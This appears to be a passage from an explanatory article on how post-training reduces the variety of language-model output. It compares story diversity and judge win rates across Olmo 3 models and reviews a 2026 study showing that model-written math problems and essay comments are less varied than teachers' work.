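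A fairer comparison is between an RL-Zero model and the Think model when it had to answer without written reasoning, since each solves about 49 per cent of the algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think model. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were twice as varied, but that may not be why voting helped it more. All correct solutions count as votes for the same answer, however different their methods, so voting works best when the wrong answers are scattered.

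A rise in total variety can also be misleading. When the Think model summarized online posts without written reasoning, the distance between its summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But a judge preferred its summaries to a reference summary only 12.5 per cent of the time, down from 38 per cent. The summary figures contradict the paper's conclusion that skipping the reasoning never restores variety, though much of the restored variety probably came from bad summaries.

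### Better stories, but fewer kinds of story

The story task had the most variety to lose. The researchers estimated the effective number of distinct stories among the 16, which would be 1 if all were identical and 16 if they had nothing in common. It fell from 6.9 for the base model to 2.6 for both final models, and the average distance between stories fell by 63 per cent. Yet a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons.

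The result doesn't show that better stories require a narrower range. Each comparison is between two stories, so it doesn't measure how much a model repeats itself. Post-training also teaches a model to follow the request and write in a style that judges like, and these changes could raise the win rate whether or not the range narrows. After its imitation stage, the Instruct model already won 93 per cent of comparisons, with a distance of 0.276 between its stories. The later stages reduced the distance to 0.202 and added only four points to the win rate.

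Springer and colleagues offer more direct evidence that the two can be separated. They pre-trained models on documents preceded by short notes on content, such as the topic and the people involved. In post-training, the models learned to write a good response from such notes, but the researchers blocked training on how to choose the notes. The finished model first writes its own notes, which keep much of the variety of pre-training, and then writes a response based on them. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85 per cent of the gap in story variety between an ordinary post-trained model and the base model, and the researchers report that it matches the quality of ordinary post-training. But a developer has to add the notes during pre-training, so the method can't repair an existing model.

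The Olmo 3 results also don't show how many of the lost stories were good enough. The base model's 6.9 kinds of story include any that wander off topic or make no sense. Readers may have lost anything from nothing, if all the kinds that disappeared were bad, to more than half their choice, if all were good. The win rate doesn't settle this, because a story can lose a comparison and still be good enough.

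Applying the same split to stories would require deciding which ones are acceptable. Sumita and colleagues did not score the quality of their stories because a prompt allows many appropriate stories, and a good one need not resemble the reference.

The measure of variety is uncertain too. The Think model's stories became more varied when measured by a count of word sequences, from 0.23 to 0.80, but less varied when measured by embeddings. Embeddings can miss things that readers notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) reports that the emotional arcs and openings of stories become repetitive even after training designed to preserve variety.

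### Teaching materials that pass the same checks

Open-ended work can have a usable boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses if its purpose is narrow enough. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared teaching materials written by people with those written by six language models, and measured variety only among materials that passed the same checks. The human materials were 1,477 problems from a school mathematics curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 teachers on students' essays.

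Every item had to be understandable. A mathematics problem also had to be solvable and relevant to its unit of the curriculum, and a comment had to be accurate and useful for the student's writing. Three language models judged each item. They disagreed about 1,616 mathematics problems. The researchers reviewed all of these by hand and overturned the majority verdict on about 423 (26.2 per cent). Judges had accepted multiple-choice questions without a correct option, for instance, and rejected valid problems that contained unnecessary information. This review would have missed any mistakes that all three judges shared.

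There were 37,056 disagreements about the essay comments, too many to read, so the researchers used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to settle them. They read 5,000 cases in which it overruled the majority and agreed with its decision in 96 per cent of them.

The table shows the average similarity between accepted items for the same unit or assignment. A higher number means less variety. In the rows marked "20 at a time", the model wrote 20 possible responses together and estimated a probability for each.

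| Author | Mathematics problems | Essay comments |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.347 | 0.246 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.651 | 0.369 |
| GPT-5.2, 20 at a time | 0.391 | 0.316 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.536 | 0.312 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 20 at a time | 0.342 | 0.295 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.664 | 0.343 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.491 | 0.317 |

With ordinary prompts, all six models were less varied than people on both tasks. Bad output can't explain the difference. At least 99.9 per cent of GPT-5.2's items passed each check, while only 85 per cent of the human problems passed the check for relevance and 88 per cent of the human comments passed the check for accuracy or usefulness. Some rejections were unfair, because judges marked down legitimate kinds of comment that models seldom write, such as personal praise or a terse "comma after to". If these comments stayed excluded, the human set looks less varied than it is.

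The comparison is with people, though, rather than with the same models before post-training, so it can't show how much variety post-training removed. It also favours the people in one respect, because curriculum writers can avoid repeating their earlier problems, while a model with an ordinary prompt writes each problem without seeing the others. When Gemini wrote 20 problems at a time, its similarity score matched the human one.

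The similarity score misses an important difference, however. Tan, Nam and colleagues also sorted the problems by what students have to do:

| | People | Models, ordinary prompt | Models, 20 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that ask for a calculation | 49% | 81% | 64% |

Under the ordinary prompt, problems that required students to analyse someone's reasoning and problems that required them to connect two representations, such as an equation and a graph, each made up fewer than 1 per cent of the models' output. Having the models write 20 problems at a time barely changed this. Much of the extra variety came from new numbers and vocabulary, which change a problem's embedding but not the kind of practice it gives a student. A language model sorted the problems, and its labels matched human labels on 88 of 100, so small differences between categories are uncertain, but the gap in calculation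 problems is large.

Training on human examples didn't solve the problem either. Two small models that imitated the teachers' comments came closer to the human similarity score, but only about 75 per cent of their comments were accurate. They also overused stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?", which can pass every check without helping the student. To exclude these comments, the judges would need a stricter test of usefulness, but they already disagreed most about accuracy and usefulness.
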